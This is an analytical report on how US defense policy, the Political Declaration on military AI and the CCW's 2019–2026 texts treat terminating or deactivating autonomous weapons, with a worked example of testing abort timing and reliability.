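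The US Department of Defense reprinted the principle in the 2023 directive, where it also told its research under secretary and its chief AI officer to work out "concrete, testable requirements" for implementing the ethics principles. This suggests the drafters didn't think the principles were testable as written.

### From a requirement to an example

The State Department published the first version of the Declaration on February 16, 2023, at a summit on military AI in The Hague. Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy* lists the Declaration's twelve measures. One called on states to "design and engineer" military AI with the ability to disengage or deactivate misbehaving systems. A separate sentence called for "other appropriate safeguards" against serious failures.

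The November version puts the safeguards first. It calls on states to adopt appropriate ones, such as the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences and the ability to respond to misbehavior, "for example by disengaging or deactivating deployed systems". Stopping a system is now one example of a response, and the ability to respond is itself only one example of a safeguard. A state can comply by adopting other safeguards, such as thorough testing and tight limits on where it uses a weapon. Even a state that chooses the ability to respond may respond by warning the crew instead of stopping the system.

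The new wording is broader in one way, since it covers risks of "failures" and not only serious ones, but overall it is still a weaker promise on termination. *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Steene and Jenks, 2023) quotes a description of the Declaration in which high-consequence applications "are capable of being deactivated if they demonstrate unintended behavior". Someone who read only that description would expect the crew's munition to have an abort function, but the November text doesn't require one.

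The new version also drops the commitment to human control over decisions about using nuclear weapons, the reference to "appropriate levels of human judgment" in the measure on care, and the plan to discuss how the measures would apply to exports of military AI.

### The drafters' commentary

Shawn Steene, a Pentagon adviser on autonomous weapons policy who helped develop the Declaration, wrote a commentary on the November text with Chris Jenks, a legal adviser to the US Army, for the website of West Point's Lieber Institute. The commentary goes through the text measure by measure but doesn't explain why the sentence on disengaging changed. Its main points about measure J are that the measure applies to all military AI, including payroll and recruiting software, and that safeguards should be stricter where failures would have more serious consequences. By that standard, a state would need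 strong safeguards for a munition with a warhead, though not necessarily an abort button.

Their example of a safeguard is an AI system that monitors a space-launch rocket and destroys it if something goes wrong, faster than a person could. This supports the board's view that automatic cutoffs can be better than human ones. The example doesn't quite fit measure J, which concerns failures in AI, because here the AI is the safeguard. Automatic destruction is also harder to do safely with weapons than with rockets. Launch operators can choose a flight path over empty sea, where debris does limited harm, but debris from a munition that destroys itself above a town may hit someone.

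### Two weapons, two results

The termination clause applies when a weapon can't complete an engagement within set limits, and it concerns only that engagement. Measure J covers deployed systems that show unintended behavior, whether or not they are attacking anything.

Suppose the crew's munition has selected a truck-mounted radar. At minute 88 the truck drives away and the munition follows, because its developer programmed it to finish any chase it had begun. At minute 94 it is still following, past the commander's 90-minute limit. The crew has clear video, a good radio link and a working abort button, but nobody presses it because everyone is busy with the next launch.

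The munition fails the directive's termination clause because it could not finish in time and continued without obtaining input. It satisfies both versions of the Declaration because the crew could see what it was doing and could have stopped it. The directive requires the weapon to stop unless someone tells it to continue, while the Declaration requires only that someone be able to stop it.

Suppose an army has homing missiles with image-recognition software but no radio receivers. Each missile destroys itself if it reaches a flight-time limit or a map boundary before it hits a target. After a faulty software update, the missiles begin to lock on to ambulances. Each one still satisfies the termination clause, because it hits its ambulance within the time limit and inside the boundary. The deployment fails both versions of the Declaration, however, because nobody can call back a missile in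 flight and the army has no procedure for spotting the pattern and withdrawing the remaining missiles.

If the army did have such a procedure, it could probably claim to comply. Measure J refers to "deployed systems", and an army that grounds the rest of its missiles after the first bad strike has deactivated deployed systems, though too late for the first ambulance. (An American missile of this kind would also have trouble with the "Governable" principle, so it passes the termination clause but perhaps not the directive as a whole.)

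The civilian van that pulls up beside the radar is an intermediate case. The munition is doing what its crew asked, so its dive is hardly unintended behavior. But the driver's death would be an unintended consequence, and the ability to "detect and avoid" such consequences is the other example in measure J. Steene and Jenks note that these consequences can follow from lawful conduct. The Declaration therefore covers the van even if no one has set a limit on vans, which is an advantage over the directive, but it does so only through an example of what a state might do.

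Unlike the directive, the Declaration does not exclude mines or cyber tools. But it applies only to AI, a concept it describes as "subject to a range of interpretations". A government could decide that an older heat-seeking missile contains no AI and falls outside the Declaration, while the directive would cover the missile whatever its software is called.

### The five questions, put to measure J

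The Declaration makes states responsible for putting safeguards in place but does not specify who or what should disengage a system. A crew, a commander, a separate processor or the system itself could do it.

The trigger, "unintended behavior", is broad but vague. The Declaration defines AI and autonomy but not this term, and it doesn't specify whose intentions count. In the truck chase, the developer intended the munition to overrun its limit, but the commander did not. "Disengage" is also undefined. It could mean pulling out of a dive, or switching off an automatic function and handing control to a person, who may then be too late to do anything.

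The Declaration sets no figure for speed or reliability. It lacks even a loose deadline like the directive's "before unacceptable levels of damage occur" for supervised weapons. Measure I, on testing, is firmer than measure J in one respect, because it calls on states to *ensure* that critical safety features have not degraded in AI that keeps learning or updating. An abort function should count as such a feature, so a state that has installed one should at least check that it still works after an update.

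The endorsing state checks its own systems. The February text called for "auditable" methods and documentation without specifying who would audit them, and the November text limits the auditing to the state's "relevant defense personnel". Steene and Jenks state explicitly that nobody outside a state's defense establishment needs to be able to audit them.

### Why accept a text like this?

On the day of the launch, Michael Klare objected in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Plan for "Responsible Military Use of AI" Constructive but Inadequate* (2023) that a state could endorse the principles and then "violate them with impunity". His colleague Shannon Bugos pointed out that the United States had resisted negotiations in Geneva on a binding instrument. A Stop Killer Robots official called the Declaration an attempt to undermine work on a treaty, according to *The United States Unveils Political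 Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), published for the American Society of International Law.

Klare was commenting on the February version, which at least required a feature that one could look for. Since November 2023, it has been hard to tell what would violate measure J, short of having no relevant safeguards at all, and this problem arises before any question of impunity.

The case for the Declaration rests mostly on the lack of better alternatives. The American Society of International Law's account describes years of modest outcomes under the consensus rule in Geneva, without agreement even on a definition. A non-binding text can cover far more than weapons, and governments that would never sign a treaty may accept it and then start to discuss how they test and switch off their systems. CNAS's *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024) concedes that the Declaration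 is neither a treaty nor a detailed framework, but calls it a blueprint for a growing consensus. This argument is reasonable if the consensus later gains some substance, but the second version of the Declaration contains less on termination than the first.

The softer wording of one measure may have had little to do with the endorsements. At the end of October 2023, eight months after the launch, the United States had announced no endorsing states. On November 1, Vice President Kamala Harris announced 32. The timing is consistent with the wording having helped, but American diplomats had also had months to recruit supporters, and the announcement coincided with Britain's AI Safety Summit.

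### Endorsements and standing in 2026

Forty-seven states had endorsed the declaration by mid-November 2023, according to *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries* (Vergun, 2023). The South China Morning Post noted that China was not among them. The endorsers did include Libya, the site of the possible Kargu-2 attacks. The total was 54 by March 2024, and Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks put it at close to 60 in late October 2024 (DefenseScoop, 2024).

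Endorsing states also commit to "release appropriate information" about how they implement the measures. The Declaration sets no format or deadline, and each state decides what is appropriate. A state could publish a page about its ethics training without disclosing whether its munitions have an abort function.

The State Department hosted the endorsing states' first plenary on March 19 and 20, 2024, with 161 participants from 60 countries, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). At the plenary, the endorsing states planned three working groups, to be chaired by Austria, Bahrain, Canada, Portugal and the United States. These groups could agree on what "disengaging" means for a given kind of weapon, but there is no public sign that they have.

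The Declaration's standing under the Trump administration is unclear, as there seems to be no public statement withdrawing or renewing the American endorsement. The nearest evidence is that the United States declined to sign a different text, a non-binding declaration of 20 principles on military AI, on February 5, 2026, at the third summit in the series that began in The Hague. Only 35 of the 85 countries present signed it, according to The Straits Times' *US, China opt out of joint declaration on use of AI*, whereas around 60 had backed the texts at each of the two earlier summits. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, said some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. Delegates also blamed tension between Washington and its European allies.

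The refusal doesn't cancel the 2023 endorsement. The sentence behind measure J comes from the "Governable" principle, which Mark Esper adopted in 2020 as Defense Secretary in Trump's first term. The principle's place in Directive 3000.09 now depends on the rewrite that Trump ordered in June 2026. The Declaration has no withdrawal procedure, so the United States could stop implementing it without telling anyone.

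## The expert group's guiding principles and draft rules

Any government can endorse the Political Declaration, but the expert group in Geneva works by consensus, so its texts must be acceptable to every CCW member, including the United States, Russia and China. The group's 2019 guiding principles contain nothing on stopping a weapon. The rolling text, which its chair began circulating in 2024, eventually included a measure on deactivation, based on ideas that governments and the Red Cross had put forward over several years.

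### Eleven principles without an off switch

The group drew up ten principles in 2018 and added one on human-machine interaction in 2019. Most concern responsibility and existing law. Under these principles, international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict) applies fully to autonomous weapons, people remain responsible for decisions to use them, and states must check whether a new weapon would be illegal. Other principles cover hacking, theft by terrorists, civilian technology, the suitability of the CCW as a forum, and the need to avoid treating machines as persons. None mentions terminating an engagement, recalling a weapon or switching it off.

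The principle on human-machine interaction comes close to requiring a way to terminate an engagement. This interaction should ensure that the use of a weapon complies with the law, but it "may take various forms" and can happen "at various stages of the life cycle". A government could therefore argue that it is enough for a crew to enter a radar type, a search area and a ninety-minute time limit into a munition before launch. The principle also lists the operational context as a factor, so a critic could reply that somebody must be able to call the munition back when it is above a busy road. That is a good argument about a particular attack, but it doesn't establish a general design requirement for the weapon.

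Another principle calls for weapons to operate within "a responsible chain of human command and control". The phrase describes a military hierarchy and does not require that a weapon can be recalled, since commanders have always been responsible for artillery shells that nobody can recall. The principle on risk mitigation is a more promising basis for a termination requirement, because an abort function is an obvious way to reduce risk. But it lets the state choose other measures instead, such as a smaller warhead or a rule that crews use the munition only over open sea.

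The principles' best basis for a duty to stop is their statement that humanitarian law applies. For states that have joined Additional Protocol I, that law includes the duty to cancel or suspend an attack. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and monitors the law of armed conflict, regards a similar duty as customary law that binds even states outside the protocol, but its version requires parties to do everything *feasible* to cancel. If the munition has no radio receiver, canceling is not feasible after launch, and the legal question becomes whether the crew should have chosen that weapon for that place. The principles therefore imply that a crew with a working abort button must press it when the van appears, but not that the munition must have a button.

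### Proposals that do address stopping

In a 2018 position paper, China defined lethal autonomous weapons by five characteristics: lethality, autonomy throughout the whole task, "impossibility for termination", indiscriminate effect, and evolution, meaning that the device learns from its surroundings and comes to exceed human expectations. A 2022 Chinese working paper used the same five to describe *unacceptable* autonomous weapons.

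If a weapon must have all five characteristics to be unacceptable, developers can easily keep a weapon out of the category. A developer could add a receiver and an abort command to a weapon that kills indiscriminately and rewrites its own behavior, and the weapon would no longer be impossible to terminate, even if the command failed under jamming or rarely worked. Removing the learning function would also be enough. The category would then cover only weapons that few armies would want, since they could neither aim nor stop them, and existing law already prohibits weapons that are indiscriminate by nature.

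Reading the list as condemning any weapon with just one of these characteristics also fails. Every rifle is lethal, and a homing missile without a receiver is impossible to terminate after launch, but China can hardly have meant to condemn either.

The 2022 paper also described *acceptable* weapons, which may be highly autonomous but stay under human control and can be suspended by people at any time. This is stricter than anything in the American directive. A diving munition can't meet the "at any time" requirement because it can't turn away in its last moments. The homing missile falls between the two categories, since it neither evolves nor can be suspended. It is unclear from China's papers whether an army may use it.

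The ICRC took a different approach in its position of May 2021. It recommended banning unpredictable autonomous weapons and those aimed at people, and regulating the rest with limits on their targets, the duration, area and scale of their use, and the situations where armies use them. It also called for human-machine interaction that ensures effective supervision and "timely intervention and deactivation". That wording usefully distinguishes intervention, such as aborting one dive, from deactivation, such as grounding a faulty batch of munitions. The ICRC didn't define "timely", but its other limits, such as using weapons only where there are no civilians, would reduce how often crews need to abort an attack.

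In 2023 the United States, with Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and others, submitted draft articles based on existing humanitarian law. The articles included mechanisms for self-destruction, self-deactivation and self-neutralization, terms that the CCW's mines protocol also uses. Self-destruction blows the munition up, self-neutralization makes it inoperable, and self-deactivation makes it inoperable when a component, such as a battery, irreversibly runs out. These mechanisms were developed largely to deal with munitions left lying on the ground. Self-deactivation is less suited to a munition in a dive, because a dead battery stops the steering while the warhead keeps falling.

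Russia's papers list forms that human control may take, including better reliability, testing, trained operators, prompt intervention and deactivation, and limits on targets, time, area and scale. The list is about as complete as the ICRC's, but Russia would let each state choose among these measures and opposes a binding instrument that would make any of them compulsory.

By 2023, every major camp had mentioned limits on time and area, and some way of ending a weapon's operation, as reasonable. The expert group's report that year called on states to limit, when necessary, the types of targets, duration, geographical scope and scale of a weapon's operation, but it included no measure on deactivation.

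### The draft of December 2025

The chair, Robert in den Bosch, produced many versions of the rolling text. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists one from November 26, 2024, and several updates in 2025, sometimes on consecutive days. The December 18, 2025 version has the fullest language on limits and stopping. Its third part lists five measures through which states "should ensure" human judgement and control, four of which relate to termination.

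| Measure | Wording | Applied to the crew's munition |
|---|---|---|
| III.7.B | Limits on "the types of targets, duration, geographical scope and the number of engagements" | The ninety minutes, the box and the radar type all count |
| III.7.C | "mission parameters" that the system cannot "significantly" modify without human intervention | The software may not give itself another hour |
| III.7.D | Weapons that "can be deactivated in a timely manner", "and/or" mechanisms for self-destruction, self-deactivation or self-neutralization | An abort command or a flight timer would do |
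| III.7.E | Operation within "a defined perimeter", against "military objects" | It must stay inside the box |

The American directive's limits arguably don't cover the search before an engagement. Measure B closes this gap because the December text limits the operation, including the search.

It also includes the number of engagements a weapon may carry out on its own, which the directive doesn't mention. If a carrier drone has twenty small munitions and software that mistakes tractors for launchers, a six-hour limit might let it release all twenty. A limit of three autonomous engagements, after which a person has to authorize more, would cap the mistakes at three, even if the radio link is down and nobody has noticed the error. Such a limit is also fairly easy to test.

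But unlike the American clause, the December text doesn't specify what must happen when a weapon can't finish within its limits. It includes both limits and a deactivation measure but doesn't connect them. A munition would presumably have to stop when its ninety minutes run out, since otherwise the limit would mean little, but the draft doesn't specify whether a dive that has already begun must end too.

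Measure D is the closest the group has come to drafting an off switch, but its "and/or" weakens it considerably. A homing missile that nobody can recall satisfies the measure if it destroys itself after a set flight time, and so does a munition with an abort command but no timer. Either design is defensible, but the wording does not guarantee that a person can stop an attack.

The ICRC's 2021 phrase covered "intervention and deactivation", while measure D covers only deactivation, which does not necessarily end a dive in progress. Read generously, measure D could count an abort command as a form of timely deactivation, and most delegates probably understood it that way. But a developer whose weapon had only a general shutdown command could still claim to comply, even though the shutdown might drop the warhead on the van.

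The December draft also has no lost-link rule. Measure C only partly addresses this gap, by prohibiting a munition from switching to a new mission because it lost its signal. If its developer programmed it from the start to finish any attack when the link fails, doing so does not modify the mission, so Measure C does not prohibit it.

### What changed from version to version

An early version, from November 8, 2024, prohibited the use of weapons that operate without context-appropriate human control and judgement, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. By December 2025 the text no longer included this prohibition. Under the new text, such control "is needed" to comply with the law, and states "should" take the listed measures. Even the earlier ban would not clearly have covered weapons that nobody can stop, because the control it required depended on the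 context. For a missile fired at a warship in an empty sea, careful choices before launch might be all the control anyone would expect.

ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), written in August for the final session, traces the limit on targets through the May and December 2025 texts and notes its removal from the July 2026 draft report. The ICRC wanted to restrict autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, missiles and military radars. The December draft used the looser phrase "military objects", though the ICRC treated it as the same restriction. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to civilian use before the strike. A weapon that had selected the bus an hour earlier would have to detect the change and break off the attack. A weapon limited to tanks would rarely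 face that problem, because a tank doesn't become a civilian object so easily.

The restriction would therefore have had some of the effect of a termination rule, but it wouldn't have saved the driver of the van, who stops beside a valid military target.

| Date | Text | Bearing on limits or stopping |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Guiding principles | Nothing specific |
| 2023 | Expert group's report | Limits on targets, duration, area and scale |
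| November 8, 2024 | Rolling text | Ban on weapons without context-appropriate human control |
| May 12, 2025 | Rolling text | Restriction to military objectives by nature |
| December 18, 2025 | Rolling text | Limits on engagements, a perimeter, deactivation "and/or" self-destruction; control "is needed" |
| July 7, 2026 | Draft report | Four measures instead of five; target restriction gone; predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability included |
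| September 3, 2026 | Revised draft report | Ban on making or stockpiling unlawful systems gone |
| September 4, 2026 | Final report | Predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability gone |

The July draft also added a requirement, absent from the December version, that a weapon's functions for identifying, selecting and engaging targets be "adequately predictable and reliable". This was the closest the group came to the fourth of the five questions, how reliably a weapon must stop. It's doubtful that the requirement covered abort commands, because identification, selection and engagement are the functions that start an attack. A weapon may perform all three predictably while its abort command fails one time in five. However, the ICRC described the requirements as covering the "operation and functioning" of the weapons, which is broad enough to include an abort command, so a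 negotiator could have argued that the requirements applied to it.

Traceability would have been useful after the event. If the van's driver died, investigators would need to know when the crew sent the abort command, whether the munition received it, and how high the munition was at that moment, all of which a log would show.

### The September session

The group's last session under its old mandate ran from August 31 to September 4, 2026. United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a machine-generated transcript, records that In den Bosch circulated a revised draft on the Thursday morning and explained his changes paragraph by paragraph. He had deleted the paragraph on manufacturing, acquiring and transferring weapons that cannot be used lawfully. He said some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening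 duties that states already had.

The wording on changing mission parameters also shifted. The December text used "significantly". In September the chair chose "material" and objected that terms like "substantially" were ambiguous, though it isn't obvious that "material" is any clearer. Somebody would still have to decide whether a munition makes a material change by extending its search from ninety minutes to ninety-five.

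Most of the delegations that spoke first were ready to accept the result. South Korea and Canada could accept it unchanged. Switzerland described it as a possible compromise but a minimum, and warned that further deletions could put the whole package at risk. Austria regretted the removal of the paragraph on manufacturing. The chair held the paragraphs on human control for informal talks that evening.

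By Friday, opposition from the United States and Russia had put agreement in doubt, Le Poidevin (2026) reported for Reuters in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*. The chair proposed to "stop the clock" while talks continued into the night, which is why official accounts date the adoption to September 4 and campaigners say the meeting ended in the early hours of September 5.

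The Washington Post reported three weeks later on what happened in those hours. According to *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*, a summary of the article by the Indian news agency IANS, American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the document on the final day, with the cameras off and civil society observers out of the room. The two delegations removed a requirement that weapons operate in a "predictable" and "reliable" manner, a provision on ethical considerations, and a requirement that humans review AI-identified targets before an attack.

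The South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo's *AI 무기 전장 확산 속 국제 규범 ‘난항’…11월 후속 논의*, citing the same article, attributes the account of the closed talks to three anonymous people. Each of the two delegations brought about ten legal experts, and smaller delegations struggled to respond to the rapid edits. One of the three described an agreement slowly dying from many minor changes.

The Post also reviewed documents, and public sources support part of its story. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) names Russia and the United States and gives a similar list of deletions, including references to design and development. Human Rights Watch campaigns for a treaty, but its list is specific enough for anyone with the drafts to check. According to a United Nations transcript, Austria told a preparatory meeting the following week that "a few delegations"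 had brought fundamental changes at the last minute, but it didn't name them.

The deletion of human review is less well supported, since Human Rights Watch doesn't mention it, and its effect depends on what the provision required. If a person had to approve each target that the software found, the munition would have to circle, send a picture of the radar and wait, and it would not attack without approval. A crew member would then have had a chance to see the van if it was already there. The December text contained a much weaker provision, an "assessment of legal obligations by a human" that paid particular attention to the effects of identifying, selecting and engaging targets. A military lawyer could carry out that assessment before launch. If the deleted words resembled the December ones, deleting them makes little difference to whether anyone can stop a dive.

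The removal of "design and development" could be more serious. A crew can abort a dive only if engineers installed a receiver years earlier. A rule on use can still influence that choice indirectly, by barring commanders from using weapons that lack the function, but by the time the rule applies, the army has bought the munitions and has a strong reason to find that they comply.

### Did the deactivation measure survive?

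The available evidence suggests but does not prove that the deactivation measure remained in the text. The December text had five measures on human control, and the July draft had four. The ICRC wanted all four kept and complained about the loss of the target restriction, but not about deactivation. When In den Bosch went through the main edits on September 3, he announced no change to a deactivation measure. Neither Human Rights Watch nor the two reports relaying the Post's article list it among the deletions.

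But negotiators reworked these paragraphs behind closed doors after his presentation, and a list of the most important deletions may leave out smaller changes, such as "and/or" becoming "or" or the removal of "timely". Anyone judging a weapon against the adopted rule needs the wording in the final report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, rather than the December draft. On the last day, delegates were referring to the measures on human control as paragraph 36.

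### Which weapons the final text covers

The adopted definition depends on what a system can do, so adding an abort button doesn't take a weapon outside it, although it would under China's five characteristics. A gun that can fire unaided is covered even when a sailor is supervising it and can switch it off.

Aurel Sari, in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), notes that earlier drafts required a system's components to be "functionally integrated", while the final text asks only that they be "operating together". The new wording could include a loose network in which one sensor finds a target, another checks it and a third device attacks, with the roles changing from case to case. The chair held that the two phrases mean the same thing. Sari doubts this, and the difference matters for termination. If a drone finds a radar, a computer in a truck selects it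 as the target and a ship launches a missile, a crew that switches off the computer deactivates part of the system, but the missile flies on. A measure requiring that "the system" can be deactivated does not specify which part must stop.

The chair also recorded, in the United Nations transcript of the last day, an understanding that a "specific group of targets" means a grouping determined by the people behind the attack, such as a particular formation. A category within which the software picks its own targets doesn't count, so a weapon that works this way stays inside the definition. This is close to the American distinction between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. It seems to imply that a swarm sent against one identified tank formation could fall outside the Geneva text. Any deactivation measure would then not apply to the swarm, even if the tanks had scattered by the time it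 arrived.

Türkiye accepted the text with reservations that bear on the measures. It understood the limit on changing mission parameters as allowing autonomous functions, including for self-protection, within parameters that a person had authorized beforehand. It also said that the references to control and human judgement should not be read as requiring constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. Türkiye did not reject an abort function in that statement, but a government could cite the statement to justify fielding a munition without one.

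### The American and Russian reasons

At the September preparatory meeting, Russia's delegate said that existing law already applies fully to weapons that use AI, and that he saw no convincing argument for additional restrictions or prohibitions. He accepted that human control is important for complying with the law, but wanted each state to decide what forms and methods that control should take. He also claimed that these weapons can reduce the harm that humanitarian law exists to limit.

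The State Department and the Russian foreign ministry did not answer the Post's questions, so the American reasons have to be inferred from earlier positions. At the March session, the United States rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, as Varella (2026) reported in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, for the disarmament program of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom. Good faith concerns a person's state of mind, so a crew that launched in good faith and with care has met that standard even if it then watches the van arrive and cannot stop the munition.

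Varella also describes a wider legal objection, attributed only to "some delegations", that concepts like human control do not appear in existing humanitarian law. In September, In den Bosch acknowledged a similar complaint about the paragraph on understanding how weapons function. Some states thought its terms had not been agreed and did not mean the same thing to everyone. The objection has some merit. The word "explainable" could exclude a neural-network seeker that hits the right target more often than an older seeker whose every step engineers can describe. Lawyers are also right to worry about a new word whose meaning a court might later decide.

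Pakistan answered in March that the safeguards should be judged by whether they address this century's problems, not by whether their wording has appeared in the law before. A rule about a new kind of weapon will usually need some new wording. The objection is also harder for the United States to sustain than for Russia. According to Segye Ilbo, the Post observed that the Pentagon's 2023 directive contains provisions similar to those the negotiators deleted. The United States evidently accepts such rules when it can write, interpret and change them by itself. The 2026 rewrite of the directive may not keep them.

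### What the November conference decided

The group had recommended that the CCW's Seventh Review Conference endorse the elements and decide how the work should continue. Support for a treaty had grown. Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favor of negotiations, including 70 of the CCW's 128 members, but a majority isn't enough to open them in the CCW.

The conference ended early on Saturday, November 21, with a two-year mandate to develop an instrument but not to negotiate a legally binding treaty. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026), UN disarmament chief Izumi Nakamitsu called this a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding text was still open. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding instrument by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and pointed to an October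 resolution in which 163 states in a General Assembly committee called for negotiations.

As of December 2026, no international rule of this kind applies to weapons beyond existing law. Delegates now have two years in which they could settle what "timely" means. Russia sees no need for new restrictions, and Türkiye said in September that the group's work should not become a step toward a binding instrument. Because the group decides by consensus, either country could keep the term vague.

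### The five questions, put to the Geneva text

The answers below follow the December 2025 wording, with the later changes that are known.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Who must act? | States "should ensure" that people can deactivate the weapon or that it has a mechanism of its own |
| What triggers it? | No trigger for deactivation; limits on time, area and number of engagements, without a stated consequence |
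| How fast? | "In a timely manner" |
| How reliably? | No standard; the July draft's "predictable and reliable" is gone |
| Who checks? | The state itself, through legal reviews, testing and internal investigations |

Under these answers, the homing missile with a flight timer and no receiver passes. A gun turret with a stop button and no limits of its own passes on deactivation but fails on duration and number of engagements. If the Geneva text's measures were binding, it would therefore be stricter than the American directive for that weapon. The munition heading for the van passes if it has either a timer or an abort command. It passes even when the command arrives too late, unless someone can show that "timely" meant before the last point at which the munition could turn away.

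The December draft provides for testing "in operational environments", including by simulation, and encourages states to exchange their practices on legal reviews. This exchange is voluntary and makes allowance for national security and companies' restrictions on proprietary information. A government could therefore describe how its lawyers review munitions in general without disclosing any trials in which the abort command failed.

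## Turning the wording into a test

Testers have to define failure before they can report how often an abort command fails. An engineer testing a munition against the US directive has to settle seven things, in roughly this order: the limits on the engagement, the trigger for ending it, the munition's required final state, the time allowed, the reliability required, the trial conditions, and the form of the record. The directive gives some guidance on most of these, but the engineer has to choose nearly all the figures.

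The figures in this example are invented. The crew's loitering munition selects the radar as its target and begins a ten-second dive. With six seconds left, the delivery van stops beside the radar.

### Limits, trigger and end state

The directive gives the categories of limits (a timeframe, a geographic area and other relevant constraints) and bases them on the intentions of the commander and operator. The engineer has to turn those intentions into values that software or a crew member can check. Limits on time and area don't protect the van's driver, so the engineer asks for a further constraint, and the commander decides that no civilian vehicle may be within fifty meters of the aim point at impact. The engineer should get this in writing before the first trial. Otherwise, after a bad result, someone can claim that the commander would have accepted one van within that distance.

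The directive's trigger is the weapon's inability to complete the engagement within its limits. An inability can't be timed directly, so the engineer needs an event to time from, such as the van's arrival, its first appearance on the crew's screen, or the moment somebody recognizes it as civilian. If timing starts at recognition, a munition with a poor camera scores too well, because the seconds in which nobody could make out the van don't count. Arrival is the safer choice, since the driver is in danger from then on.

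The engineer also has to know whether the weapon or the operator should act. The termination clause allows a weapon either to terminate the engagement by itself or to obtain operator input, and a munition might have both an automatic cutoff and an abort button. Each needs its own trials with the other disabled. Otherwise, a quick crew member could hide a broken cutoff by always aborting before the cutoff was due to trigger.

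The directive requires the weapon to "terminate the engagement" but doesn't specify what the munition should do next. It could climb and circle, crash in an empty field, or blow itself up in the air, perhaps above the van. Rules for test ranges are more specific. Ranges use flight termination systems, which end the flight of a missile, rocket or drone that goes astray. The Range Commanders Council's *Flight Termination Systems Commonality Standard* (2025), which sets common rules for American ranges, requires that termination be irrevocable, that the debris endanger no protected area even in the worst wind, and that the termination not detonate the propellant.

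Irrevocability matters for the munition too. Suppose it pulls up, circles for thirty seconds, selects the same radar again and dives while the van is still there. It has terminated one engagement and begun another, so a trial that ended at the pull-up would count as a success. The engineer should keep the cameras running for several minutes after the pull-up and require that the munition not attack again without a new command.

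The US Department of Defense directive defines terms that could describe end states, but its termination clause doesn't use them. It defines an "operating state" as a variable or vector that reflects a system's status, and a "state transition matrix" as a description of the system's ability to move from one state to another. An engineer could define "circling, with attacks disabled" as an operating state and then check whether the munition can reach it from every stage of an attack. The munition can't reach that state during the last moments of its dive, and the test plan should record this.

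### Six seconds

A crew member watching the video has to notice the van and decide to abort. Then the command has to reach the munition, and the munition has to turn away. The table gives the time for each step over a good radio link and over one that adds a second of delay.

| Step | Fast link | Slow link |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing the van | 2.0 s | 2.0 s |
| Deciding to abort | 1.5 s | 1.5 s |
| Command link | 0.5 s | 1.5 s |
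| Turning away | 1.5 s | 1.5 s |
| Total | 5.5 s | 6.5 s |
| Time available | 6.0 s | 6.0 s |
| Result | Abort succeeds | Abort fails |

Over the slow link, the command arrives with one second left, and the munition needs a second and a half to turn.

The directive's wording doesn't settle which of these results complies. If the commander never set a constraint on vehicles, both do, including the one that kills the driver, because the munition hits the intended radar on time and inside its area. If the commander did set one, the munition could no longer finish within its constraints once the van stopped, so it had to terminate or obtain input. Over the slow link it did neither in time, so a strict engineer would record a failure. The developer could answer that the directive requires only "sufficient confidence", which one late abort in an unlucky case needn't undermine. The successful abort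 is also open to challenge because its margin was only half a second, and a crew member who took 2.6 seconds to notice the van would have been too late.

The result also depends on when the engineer has the van arrive. The abort works over either link if the van stops eight seconds before impact, but fails over both if it stops five seconds before. A diving munition can't abort successfully right up to impact, so a test needs a cutoff, the latest moment at which an abort must still work. Neither the directive nor the word "timely" in the Geneva draft sets one. Without it, a developer who picks eight seconds and a critic who picks five can both test honestly and reach opposite conclusions.

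The two human steps take 3.5 of the 5.5 seconds over the fast link, and accidents and experiments with supervising operators have shown that they are the hardest to predict. A munition that detected the van with its own camera in half a second would need only two seconds in all, but false alarms would make it break off some attacks that should have continued.

The Range Commanders Council handles a similar problem without limiting the total delay. Its standard requires the time from command to termination to be specified, repeatable and short enough to stop the vehicle before it endangers a protected area. According to a note in the standard, most ranges accept a delay of up to 250 milliseconds. Range staff then have to add the other delays, including tracking, displays, transmission and the safety officer's reaction time. A slower system may still fly, but perhaps on fewer flight paths or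 only in lighter winds.

An army could treat the munition in the same way. A van at 50 kilometers an hour covers about 90 meters in 6.5 seconds. If the crew aborts whenever a civilian vehicle comes within 140 meters of the radar, even the slow link is good enough for traffic at that speed, because either the munition has time to turn away or it hits while the van is still at least about 50 meters from the radar. Over the fast link, about 126 meters would be enough. The drawback is that traffic on any road within 140 meters could keep interrupting attacks, and the army might decide, based on the measured delay, not to use this munition near roads at all.

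### How many trials

To show how often the abort works, the engineer needs a series of trials and some arithmetic.

If the abort works with probability R in each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is Rⁿ. The engineer wants a series long enough that a munition with reliability R or worse would have at most a 5 percent chance of getting through it without a failure. Setting Rⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for n gives:

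n = ln(0.05) / ln(R), rounded up

| Reliability to show, with 95 percent confidence | Trials needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 90 percent | 29 |
| 99 percent | 299 |
| 99.9 percent | 2,995 |

A short test series is weak evidence of reliability. Ten successful aborts in ten trials support a reliability of only about 74 percent, while a thousand in a thousand support about 99.7 percent. A plan that allows one failure needs more trials, 46 to support 90 percent reliability and 473 to support 99 percent.

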